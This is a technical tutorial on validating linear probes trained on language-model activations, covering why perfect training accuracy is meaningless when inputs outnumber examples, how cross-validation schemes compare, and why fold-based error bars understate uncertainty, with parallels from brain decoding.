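# Validating linear probes on neural network activations: cross-validation, error bars and sample size

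## Linear probes, brain decoding and the problem of few examples

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing that input. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples, leave the network unchanged, and report how often the probe is right. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers trained classifiers on recorded brain activity for more than a decade before anyone probed artificial networks this way. Both fields often have far fewer examples than measurements per example, and even an excellent accuracy figure can then mean very little.

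### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. In a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each, a 20-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

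A probe uses only a small part of this. Most researchers pick one layer and take the activation at the last token, because in a typical language model each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt. Others average over all positions, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do for the basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Researchers usually don't know beforehand which layer will work best, so they commonly fit one probe per layer and keep the layer with the best score on a separate development set. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in the training data shows up in a model's behaviour, does this.

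### Training a probe

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. A linear probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry and $b$ sets the threshold. If the score is above zero the probe predicts the positive class ("true", say), and otherwise the negative one. Ways of training a probe differ only in how they find $w$ and $b$.

The commonest is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and looks for the weights that minimise

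$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The bracket measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The last term, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights times a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses.

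The penalty stops the weights from growing forever when a hyperplane (a flat surface, which in two dimensions is a line) separates the two classes perfectly. Without it, multiplying all the weights by ten would make every prediction more confident and lower the first term further. When $d$ exceeds $N$, a great many weight vectors fit the training labels equally well, and the penalty selects one with small weights.

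The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu_1$, average those of the negative examples to get $\mu_0$, and set

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad b = -\,w \cdot \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2}.$$

The direction runs from the negative class mean to the positive one, and the threshold is halfway between them. For example, if the activations are two-dimensional and the means are (3, 1) for the positive class and (1, 1) for the negative class, $w$ is (2, 0) and $b$ is −4. A new activation at (2.5, 7) scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as positive. This method has no penalty to tune, but it ignores how the entries of the activation vary together.

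### What people conclude from the accuracy

A probe that does well on examples it was not trained on suggests that the activations carry information about the property and that later layers could use it. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) make this inference for both brains and networks in *Probing artificial neural networks*. For example, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a logistic probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and ungrammatical versions made by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. On human-curated collections, the probe separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the probabilities that the language model assigns to them. It did worse than those probabilities on pairs that differed in plausibility rather than grammar. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired, to some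 extent, a distinction between grammatical and merely likely sentences.

The other use is monitoring. A company that runs a language model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their work on probes for cyber-attack requests informed the misuse probes now running in Google's Gemini. For monitoring, the company needs to know how often the probe will be wrong on future prompts, and it hardly matters what the network "represents".

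In research, even a correct accuracy figure doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) stresses this limit, which arises because probing is correlational. Neuroscientists illustrate a similar problem with the retina. A flexible enough classifier could identify objects from retinal signals, but this wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. Restricting the probe to a linear one helps but doesn't remove the problem. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear readout recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights once the network was about 100 units wide. With few examples, the accuracy figure itself is also often wrong.

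### Brain decoding

Brain decoding means predicting a stimulus, a task or a diagnosis from recorded brain activity with a trained classifier. The inputs are voxels (the small cubes into which an MRI scan divides the brain) or the readings of sensors around the head. Each example is one trial, in which a person looks at a picture of a face or a house, or one subject, if the aim is to tell patients from healthy people. Scanner time is expensive, so examples are scarce. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, write that studies typically have hundreds of observations, which is a decent number for brain imaging but far fewer than is normal in machine learning. Most of the classifiers are linear, like the probes, and use either logistic regression or support vector machines (which use a slightly different measure of misfit). The L2 penalty is by far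 the most common. The statistical problem is nearly the same as in probing, with entries of an activation in place of voxels and prompts in place of trials.

Probes can be short of examples even when text is plentiful, because trustworthy labels are often hard to get. Wang and colleagues built their synthetic sentences because collections with human judgements tend to be small and expensive, and a probe trained on one could easily overfit, meaning that it would fit chance features of its training examples.

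### Why a perfect training score is empty

Take an invented example. A researcher writes 100 prompts, 50 containing a true statement and 50 a false one, and records for each the activation at the last token of one middle layer, a vector of 8,192 numbers. A logistic-regression probe with a weak penalty, trained on all 100, then labels all 100 correctly. (The prompts, the network and every score in this example are made up.)

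The researcher could have assigned the labels by tossing a coin and still got 100%. Varoquaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that stores every training image with its label and looks the label up on request. It never errs on an image it has stored and is useless on any other. A linear probe, though simple, can also fit its training labels perfectly when it has more inputs than examples. The researcher wants weights such that $w \cdot x_i + b$ equals +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one. That makes 100 equations in 8,193 unknowns (8,192 weights and the threshold term). As long as the equations are independent, they have a solution for any pattern of +1 and −1 labels.

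A classical result in geometry gives the exact count. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, and suppose they are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. There are $2^N$ ways of labelling the points with two classes. The number that a hyperplane with a threshold term can separate is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

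The result is usually named after Thomas Cover, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier proofs. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose we add one point to $N$ existing ones. If a hyperplane that separates the old points according to their labels can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones; otherwise it gives one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a fixed point removes one dimension, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings give two new ones, and $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$. Applying this recursion down to a single point gives the formula.

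When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, so every labelling is linearly separable. For example, a line can realise all 8 labellings of three points in a plane, provided the points are not on one line. With four points the formula gives 14 out of 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that put opposite corners together. In the invented example, $N$ is 100 and $d+1$ is 8,193, so a perfect linear probe exists for every one of the roughly $10^{29}$ ways to divide the 100 prompts in half. Separability is guaranteed only up to 8,193 prompts, but Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that a random labelling still has an even chance of being separable at $N = 2(d+1)$, here 16,386 prompts.

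Real data can violate the assumption of general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to data with low-dimensional structure and find that the capacity to separate depends on the number of dimensions the data span, not on the length of the vector. If the 100 activations lay in a flat 20-dimensional slice of the space, a random labelling of them would almost never be separable. The researcher can check this quickly by adding a column of ones to the table of activations and computing its rank. If the rank is 100, every labelling is separable.

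Training accuracy is also unreliable with a simpler probe. Suppose a difference-of-means probe is trained on pure noise, with each prompt represented by 8,192 independent random numbers of variance one and 50 prompts assigned at random to each class. Each training activation makes up one-fiftieth of its own class mean, which alone pushes its score about 164 units towards the correct side. The other 99 prompts add random scatter with a standard deviation of about 18. The probe therefore labels essentially every training prompt correctly, but it is right only half the time on new prompts. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which weakens the effect without removing it.

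Cover also showed that a perfect fit to the training labels does not determine how a new point is classified. If a 101st prompt is added to the example, the total is still below 8,193, so some hyperplanes that separate the first 100 correctly classify the new prompt as true and others classify it as false. Cover noted that he had left out two things, the tendency of real categories to cluster and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes. Probes work on new prompts because of these two things, and the only way to find out how much they help is to test the probe on prompts it has not seen.

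### Cross-validation

With 100 prompts, setting aside a large test set would leave too little to train on. Cross-validation gets round this by letting every prompt serve in a test part once. For the invented example the steps are:

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into five folds of 20, each with ten true and ten false statements.
2. Set one fold aside and train a fresh probe on the other 80 prompts.
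3. Run that probe on the 20 prompts in the fold set aside, and count its correct answers.
4. Throw the probe away, and do the same for each of the other four folds.
5. Average the five test scores.

Suppose the five counts are 18, 16, 19, 17 and 17. They add up to 87 out of 100, a cross-validated accuracy of 87%. Because 80 is also well below 8,193, each probe labelled all 80 of its training prompts correctly, so the training scores did not reveal the 13 mistakes on held-out prompts.

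The 87% estimates generalisation accuracy, the share of correct predictions on new examples from a stated population, here further prompts of the kind the researcher wrote. The probe that the researcher goes on to use is normally a sixth one, trained on all 100 prompts, and its accuracy has not been measured because no untouched prompts remain to test it on. Five folds is only one way to split the prompts, and other ways estimate somewhat different things.

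### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly. It misleads when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose a test set has two positive examples, with scores of 2.1 and −0.2, and four negative ones, with scores of 0.5, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.7. With the threshold at zero, the probe labels one positive and three negatives correctly, for an accuracy of 4 in 6, or 67%. A probe that labeled every example negative would also be 67% accurate.

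Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in each class. In the small test set it is the mean of 50% and 75%, or 62.5%. The probe that labels every example negative drops to 50%, the same as guessing between two classes. In the invented example of 100 prompts, the classes are the same size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 87%. The false-positive rate, which matters most for monitoring, is the share of negative examples that the probe flags. In the small test set it is 1 in 4.

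AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The small set has 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs. The positive at 2.1 scores above all four negatives and the positive at −0.2 scores above three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It is higher than the other two values because the probe ranks the examples better than it classifies them at the current threshold. A threshold of −0.4 would have caught both positives with no additional false positives.

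Wang and colleagues used AUROC because some of their test sets were unbalanced and because a sentence's probability has no natural cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the network, a probe trained only on English scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for sentence probabilities. A deployed monitor needs a threshold, though, and two probes with the same AUROC can flag very different numbers of harmless prompts at their chosen thresholds.

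## Ways of splitting the data and what each one estimates

In the invented example, five-fold cross-validation gave 87%, and the researcher then trained a sixth probe on all 100 prompts. The 87% could be an estimate of the sixth probe's accuracy on new prompts, or of the average accuracy on new prompts across many such probes, each trained on a fresh set of 100 prompts written by the researcher.

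Write $D$ for a training set of $N$ examples, $f_D$ for the probe trained on it, and $(x, y)$ for a new example from the population. The two quantities are

$$A_D = P\big(f_D(x) = y \mid D\big), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[A_D].$$

We call $A_D$ the probe's own accuracy and $A$ the average accuracy. A probe's own accuracy changes with the training set, while the average depends only on the population, the training method and $N$. A company about to deploy the sixth probe needs that probe's own accuracy. A researcher who claims that a linear probe can read truth from a certain layer, or that logistic regression beats the difference of means, needs the average, because anyone who repeats the work will write different prompts.

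### Which of the two cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation does not always estimate the final probe's own accuracy, even though the folds come from the same data as that probe. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for one special case, linear regression by ordinary least squares, which predicts a number and is fitted by minimising squared error without any penalty. They assumed that the true outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. Given the inputs, the cross-validated error is then statistically independent of the fitted model's own error.

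The full model's own error depends on the data only through the fitted weights. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the full model's predictions. This is because adding the same linear function of the inputs to every outcome adds that function to the predictions of each model fitted during cross-validation, so the errors on the held-out points stay the same. Subtracting the full model's predictions from the outcomes is one such change, and it leaves only the residuals. In the Gaussian linear model, the fitted weights and the residuals are independent (a textbook result), so the two errors are also independent.

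As a result, if two researchers use identical inputs but measure the outcomes separately, with independent noise, the first learns as much about her own model's error from the second's cross-validation as from her own.

Bates and colleagues then let the input values vary too. If the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of examples and stays below it, the correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's own error goes to zero, and cross-validation estimates the average error over training sets more precisely than the model's own error. If the number of input variables stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the difference between these two errors soon becomes too small to matter. The same results hold for leave-one-out, for the bootstrap, and for a single held-out set when the researcher refits on all the data afterwards.

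None of this is proved for logistic regression. In simulations with unpenalised logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the cross-validated error was weakly correlated with the fitted model's own error, though more strongly than for least squares, and was again a slightly more precise estimate of the average error. With ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty), the correlation rose to as much as 15%. They guess that a penalised model overfits less, which leaves the held-out points "fresher". A typical probe has an L2 penalty and far more inputs than examples, and the theorem excludes both. It is therefore a reasonable but unproven extrapolation that the 87% estimates the average accuracy and gives little information about whether the sixth probe is better or worse than average. If the sixth probe's own accuracy matters, the safe course is to test it on newly labelled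 prompts.

### Five schemes applied to 100 prompts

The common ways of splitting the data differ in how many examples each probe trains on, how many probes the researcher must fit, and how evenly testing is spread across the examples.

| Scheme | Training prompts per probe | Probes to fit | Times each prompt serves as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out set of 20% | 80 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Five-fold | 80 | 5 | 1 |
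| Ten-fold | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 random splits, 20% held out | 80 | 50 | about 10, varying by chance |
| Bootstrap, 50 resamples | about 63 different ones | 50 | about 18, varying by chance |

Every splitting scheme usually takes little compute, because the researcher runs the network over the prompts only once and stores the activations. An L2 penalty reduces the work further. The best weight vector is then a weighted sum of the training activations, so fitting the probe requires only the inner products between activations. For 100 prompts, these form a 100 by 100 table that the researcher computes once per layer and reuses in every split. Rescaling the activation entries separately within each training part changes the inner products, so the table must then be recomputed. For a difference-of-means probe, leaving out one prompt with activation $x$ from a class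 of 50 only changes that class's mean from $\mu$ to $(50\mu - x)/49$.

**A single held-out set.** The researcher trains on 80 prompts and tests on the other 20. If she then uses that probe, the score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, which no other scheme in the table offers. But the estimate is noisy. If the true accuracy is 87%, a score from 20 independent tests has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13 / 20}$, or 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for 100 tests of one fixed probe. If she retrains on all 100 prompts but reports the old score, that score estimates the accuracy of probes trained on 80 prompts and will usually be too low for the new probe.

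In one of the logistic-regression simulations by Bates and colleagues, with 100 examples and 20 inputs, models trained on all the data were wrong 28.7% of the time on average. Ten-fold cross-validation put the error at 30.4%, and a single 80/20 split put it at 33.3%. For least squares with Gaussian inputs the average squared error has an exact formula,

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

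where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $p$ the number of inputs and $n$ the number of training examples. With 20 inputs this comes to 1.25 times the noise variance for 100 examples, 1.26 for 99, 1.29 for 90 and 1.34 for 80.

The bias depends on how steeply accuracy is still rising with the number of training examples. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. On Qwen-3-8B, AUROC kept improving as they added labels, but only modestly beyond 128 to 256 examples. On a similar task, training on 800 of 1,000 labels would therefore reduce accuracy very little. If only 40 labels are available, accuracy is probably still rising steeply at 32 training examples, so it is worth using more folds.

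**K-fold cross-validation.** Five-fold cross-validation has the same bias as a single 80/20 split but tests on all 100 prompts. Under the least-squares formula above, ten folds cut the bias by more than half but require twice as many fits. The score still depends somewhat on how the shuffle assigned prompts to folds.

**Leave-one-out** trains 100 probes, each on 99 prompts, and tests each probe on the prompt left out. The training set is only one prompt smaller than the full set, so this adds almost no bias. The data can be split this way only once, so the score doesn't depend on a shuffle. Sweeping 80 layers takes 8,000 fits, which is manageable when each fit uses only the small table of inner products.

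**Repeated random splits.** The researcher draws 20 test prompts at random, trains on the rest, and repeats this 50 times. The bias is the same as with five folds, but the number of times each prompt is tested now varies by chance, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.8 here. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that, if one ignores the effects of refitting, this unevenness raises the leading part of the variance by a fraction $p/(qS)$, where $p$ is now the share of the data used for training, $q$ the share used for testing and $S$ the number of splits. With an 80/20 split, the increase is 40% for 10 splits and 8% for 50. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation need the same 50 fits and avoid this increase, because every prompt is tested exactly ten times.

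In the **bootstrap**, the researcher draws 100 times with replacement from the 100 prompts, which gives about 63 different ones, then trains the probe on those and tests it on the roughly 37 that were never drawn. This scheme has the largest bias of the five. Bates and colleagues tried it on a crop-mapping dataset, using sparse logistic regression on 50 examples to tell corn from oats. The true average error was 10.5%, while ten-fold cross-validation estimated 10.7% and the bootstrap estimated 14.4%.

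A well-known correction, the .632 estimator, adds 0.632 times the bootstrap error to 0.368 times the training error. On the crop data it lowered the estimate to 12.0%. The correction is dangerous for probes because a probe can have zero training error even when the labels are random. With coin-toss labels, the weakly penalised probe in the invented example still has a training error of zero and a bootstrap error of about 50%. The corrected error is therefore about 32%, which makes a probe that has learnt nothing appear 68% accurate.

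### The brain-decoding evidence against leave-one-out

Neuroscientists used leave-one-out for years, and the best-known advice against it comes from Varoquaux and colleagues, who compared cross-validation schemes on real brain recordings. They used 31 two-class tasks from seven functional MRI datasets and one anatomical MRI dataset. The tasks ranged from identifying which of two kinds of picture a person was viewing to predicting gender from maps of grey matter, and each had between 80 and about 400 examples. They also used four tasks based on magnetoencephalography (MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields) from 52 people doing a memory exercise.

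Checking a cross-validated score requires a better measurement to compare it with. Varoquaux and colleagues set aside half of each MRI dataset, keeping each subject or recording session whole. They ran cross-validation within the other half and compared its score with the accuracy on the half they had set aside. They repeated this for ten different half-and-half splits of each dataset. For the MEG data, they set aside one of each person's two runs, then the other.

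Leaving out one example at a time gave scores that were far too high when training and test data came from the same person. Scans from one session resemble each other, so the training set contained near-copies of the test scan. Leaving out a whole session or subject removed most of this bias. Holding out a random 20% of the sessions or subjects, and repeating this 10 to 50 times, did better still, with less scatter around the validation score than leaving out one session or subject at a time. The study therefore recommends repeated random splits with 20% held out, and more generally test sets of 10% to 20%, because a very small test set gives an unstable score and a very large one leaves too little data for training.

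Most of the problem in this study came from related examples appearing in both the training and test sets, and larger test sets alone don't fix that. If a researcher writes prompts in pairs of a statement and its negation, leave-one-out always trains on the partner of the test prompt. Five-fold cross-validation that ignores the pairs still does so about 80% of the time.

The validation scores used to judge the schemes were also imprecise. The best-known dataset in the study had about 209 examples per task, so the validation half had roughly 105. At 75% accuracy, a score from that many examples has a standard error of about 4 points, even if all the examples are independent. Some of the scatter the study found, which typically exceeded 10 points in each direction, is therefore noise in the validation score. That noise affects every scheme alike, so the ranking of the schemes is more trustworthy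 than the measured size of their errors.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) gives a cleaner comparison, using simulated data. The examples are independent draws from two Gaussian classes, which a linear support vector machine separates with about 75% accuracy, and 10,000 new points measure that accuracy almost exactly. Fifty random splits still estimated it with slightly smaller errors than leave-one-out. Varoquaux prefers the random splits but notes that they won't fix the large errors that come with small samples.

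### The case for leave-one-out

O'Connell and Speiser consider the usual argument against leave-one-out misleading. According to that argument, the 100 leave-one-out probes share nearly all their training data, so their mistakes are correlated and averaging their results doesn't reduce the variance much. The overlap does make the test results covary, but the variance depends on each example's total influence on the final score, both through its own test and through all the probes it helps to train. In every K-fold scheme, each example has the same share of the testing and the same share of the training, so to leading order the covariances add up to the same amount for 5 folds as for 100.

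What remains is a smaller difference, and it tends to favour leave-one-out. For $K$ folds repeated $R$ times with fresh shuffles, O'Connell and Speiser show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = V_{\text{sample}}(m) + \frac{V_{\text{split}}}{R}.$$

Here $V_{\text{sample}}(m)$ is the variance due to which examples the researcher collected, when each probe trains on $m$ of them, and $V_{\text{split}}$ is the variance due to the random assignment to folds. For leave-one-out, $V_{\text{split}}$ is zero, so it has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme as long as $V_{\text{sample}}$ doesn't rise with the size of the training set. O'Connell and Speiser expect this condition to hold for well-behaved learners, although they also construct exceptions.

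The proof assumes independent examples, so it doesn't contradict the results on correlated brain scans. The small advantage of random splits on independent simulated data is harder to reconcile with the proof. One likely reason is that the two comparisons measure different things. O'Connell and Speiser study how much the score varies around its mean, while Varoquaux measured how far the score is from the accuracy of the one classifier trained on all the data (the own accuracy). A scheme can do slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other.

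It is also unclear how well the theory describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. O'Connell and Speiser tested it on a smoothing method with two inputs and 250 to 1,000 examples. With 250 examples and squared error, the variance fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out, as predicted. The claim that the number of folds barely matters also requires the joint effects of several examples on the fit to be small compared with their separate effects. This may not hold for a barely penalised probe with very many inputs.

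For accuracy on independent prompts, the warning that leave-one-out has high variance looks overstated. With balanced classes, though, removing a prompt leaves its class one short in training, which can push a probe's accuracy below 50% when the activations carry no signal. Repeated ten-fold cross-validation with balanced folds avoids most of this problem with little increase in bias or variance, so it is a sensible default.

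AUROC is an exception because it compares pairs of examples, each with one true and one false statement. Leave-one-out puts a single prompt in each test part, so it can't compute an AUROC there. Pooling the scores from all 100 probes and ranking them together would compare scores from probes with different scales and thresholds. In the invented example, five-fold cross-validation puts 10 true and 10 false statements in each fold, so it compares 500 of the 2,500 possible pairs in total. Ten-fold cross-validation compares only 250.

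O'Connell and Speiser show that this adds noise from the random split, which grows with the number of folds. In their simulations, AUROC had lower variance with five folds than with ten. They recommend dividing each class into $K$ folds separately and holding out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. With five folds per class, this takes 25 fits and compares each of the 2,500 positive-negative pairs exactly once, using scores from the same probe.

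### Why repeating the splits only helps up to a point

The variance formula also shows that repeating cross-validation helps little after the first few repetitions. Suppose, in the invented example, that random variation in the sample contributes a standard deviation of 3.7 points and random variation in a single five-fold split contributes 1.5. One run of cross-validation then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.7^2 + 1.5^2}$, or 4.0 points. Averaging ten repetitions reduces this to 3.73, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 3.70.

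Every repetition uses the same 100 prompts. If the researcher happened to write unusually easy statements, the average score will be too high no matter how many times the data is reshuffled, and only new prompts can correct it.

Repetition is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and stops a researcher from reporting one lucky shuffle. But the spread of the repeated scores is not the uncertainty of the result. In this example, the repeated scores would differ by about 1.5 points, and the standard error of their average would shrink towards zero as the researcher added more shuffles, while the actual uncertainty stayed at 3.7 points.

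### Training on a handful of examples and testing on thousands

Sometimes the test set is large and the training set is tiny. A researcher might want to know how well a probe works for people who can label only eight prompts, and have thousands of labelled prompts to test it on. Say she trains a difference-of-means probe on four true and four false statements, tests it on 5,000 others, and finds an accuracy of 78%. (These scores are invented too.)

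The test set adds very little uncertainty here. With 5,000 independent test examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22 / 5000}$, or 0.6 percentage points. If she plans to use this particular probe, she knows its accuracy well and can stop testing.

She does not yet know how well probes trained on eight prompts do in general. She takes nine more non-overlapping sets of eight prompts, trains a probe on each, and tests them all on the same 5,000. Including the first probe's, the ten scores are 78, 66, 83, 71, 74, 59, 81, 76, 69 and 73%, with a mean of 73% and a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The 78% was a precise measurement of the first probe, which happened to be better than average.

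For $M$ independent test examples, the variance of a single score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \mathrm{Var}(A_D) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_D(1-A_D)]}{M}.$$

The second part comes from the finite test set and is about 0.4 squared points here. The first comes from the training draw and is about 51. Enlarging the test set from 5,000 to 50,000 would shrink only the second part, so it would be wasted effort. Averaging over more training draws shrinks the first. With ten draws, the standard error of the mean is $7.2/\sqrt{10}$, or 2.3 points, and getting it down to 1 point would take about 52 draws. That means 416 labelled prompts for training, which she can take from the test set without missing them. (The test noise of up to 0.6 points doesn't average out, because all the probes share one test set, but it is small by comparison.)

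The draws need to be separate sets, or at least come from a pool much larger than eight. If she had only 16 prompts and kept drawing eight from them, the probes would share many training examples, and their scores would vary less than if each probe were trained on fresh prompts.

The training draw can matter with larger training sets too. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, which scored predicted probabilities by their squared distance from the labels, refitting accounted for 45% of the leading part of the variance. In a plot of accuracy against the number of training labels, like the one Srey and colleagues made with AUROC, the draw matters most at the smallest training sizes. With a single draw per point, the curve there can jump or even dip just because of which examples were drawn, so it is best to plot the mean and spread over several draws at each size.

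## Error bars for a cross-validated accuracy

In the invented example, the five folds gave a total of 87 correct answers out of 100. An error bar should show how much that score would vary across different sets of 100 prompts. The easiest one to compute treats the 100 answers as independent tests of one fixed probe. Cross-validation breaks that assumption, and the real uncertainty is usually larger than this error bar shows.

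### The binomial interval

If a fixed probe with accuracy $p$ classifies $n$ independent prompts, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution, and the share it gets right, $\hat p$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The simplest 95% interval substitutes the observed 0.87 for $p$ and extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, from 80.4% to 93.6%. This method is unreliable when the observed accuracy is near 100%. It gives a probe that gets 20 out of 20 right an error bar of zero, although a probe with a true accuracy of 90% would get that score about one time in eight.

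The Wilson interval fixes this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score. It contains every $p$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ standard deviations of $\hat p$, using the standard deviation that belongs to that $p$:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Solving the quadratic equation for the two endpoints gives

$$p = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

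For 87 correct out of 100, the numerator is 0.889 ± 0.069 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%. It extends further below 87% than above it because scores scatter more when the true accuracy is 80% than when it is 94%. For 20 correct out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.

### How large the errors are in practice

Varoquaux's simulation of two Gaussian classes, with a linear classifier tuned to 75% accuracy, shows how far cross-validation departs from this best case. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, between the cross-validated score and the accuracy on new points over 1,000 repetitions. The first row gives the rounded bounds that Varoquaux recommends as a rule of thumb, based on both the simulation and the brain recordings. The last row is the binomial calculation for a fixed classifier at 75% accuracy.

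| | 30 examples | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |
| Simulation, leave-one-out | ±18.9 | ±10.3 | ±5.9 | ±2.9 |
| Simulation, 50 random splits | ±15.3 | ±8.1 | ±4.1 | ±2.1 |
| Binomial | ±13.0 | ±7.1 | ±4.1 | ±2.3 |

These are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so 90% of the errors fall between them. With 100 examples, 5% of scores are at least 10 points too high and another 5% are at least 10 points too low. A 95% interval would be about a fifth wider, or ±12 points.

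With random splits, the errors are close to the binomial value for 300 or more examples. With leave-one-out, they are still well above it at 1,000 examples, which is odd because removing one example out of 1,000 should hardly change the classifier.

Varoquaux also repeated the experiment with the best possible classifier, derived from the two known distributions instead of trained on the data. The errors in the estimated accuracy were similar, so most of the error comes from which examples happened to be available for testing, and stabler training would help only a little. Small samples are the norm in brain imaging, where the median across 642 studies was 89 observations.

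Correlated examples make the errors larger. Varoquaux warns that the rule of thumb can be much too optimistic for them, and also for very unstable classifiers. If the researcher wrote her 100 prompts by filling in ten templates, the binomial interval treats them as 100 separate pieces of evidence when there may be closer to ten. (Resampling whole templates instead of prompts deals with this.)

### Why the spread across folds is too small

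Papers often report the standard error across folds. The five folds scored 90, 80, 95, 85 and 85%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives a standard error of 2.5 points, less than the binomial best case of 3.4 points.

Part of this is luck, since a spread estimated from five scores is imprecise. But dividing by $\sqrt5$ also assumes that the scores are independent, and they aren't. Any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 prompts, and the prompts that test one probe help to train the other four. If the 100 prompts happen to give the probe a poor direction, all five scores fall together, and the spread between them doesn't reflect that shared error.

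Suppose each of $K$ fold scores has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. Let $S^2$ be the sample variance of the scores. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2] = v(1-\rho).$$

The usual squared standard error, $S^2/K$, therefore estimates only the second part of the variance and misses $v\rho$. Averaging more random splits of the same size shrinks the second part towards zero while $v\rho$ stays the same.

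For 100 examples and 50 random splits, Varoquaux found that the fold-based error bar was ±2.0 points, while the actual error was ±8.1. The random test sets overlap, so their scores are strongly correlated. With leave-one-out, the figures were ±7.4 and ±10.3. Each leave-one-out fold contains a single prediction, which is either right or wrong, so the fold-based error bar is the same as the binomial one.

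Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested fold-based intervals on about 1,800 real tabular datasets. For each one, Roth held out half the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the interval for the AUROC contained the AUROC measured on the held-out half. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, contained it only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t-distribution for five scores, raised this to 70%.

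These figures exaggerate the problem, because the AUROC on the half set aside is itself noisy. If it is about as noisy as the cross-validated score, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. The small number of folds explains some of the remaining shortfall. With five independent scores, the interval would contain the AUROC about 76% of the time using the 1.96 multiplier and about 88% using 2.78. The measured rates of 55% and 70% are still about 20 points lower, and the obvious explanation is that the folds are correlated.

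### Why no formula can fix this in general

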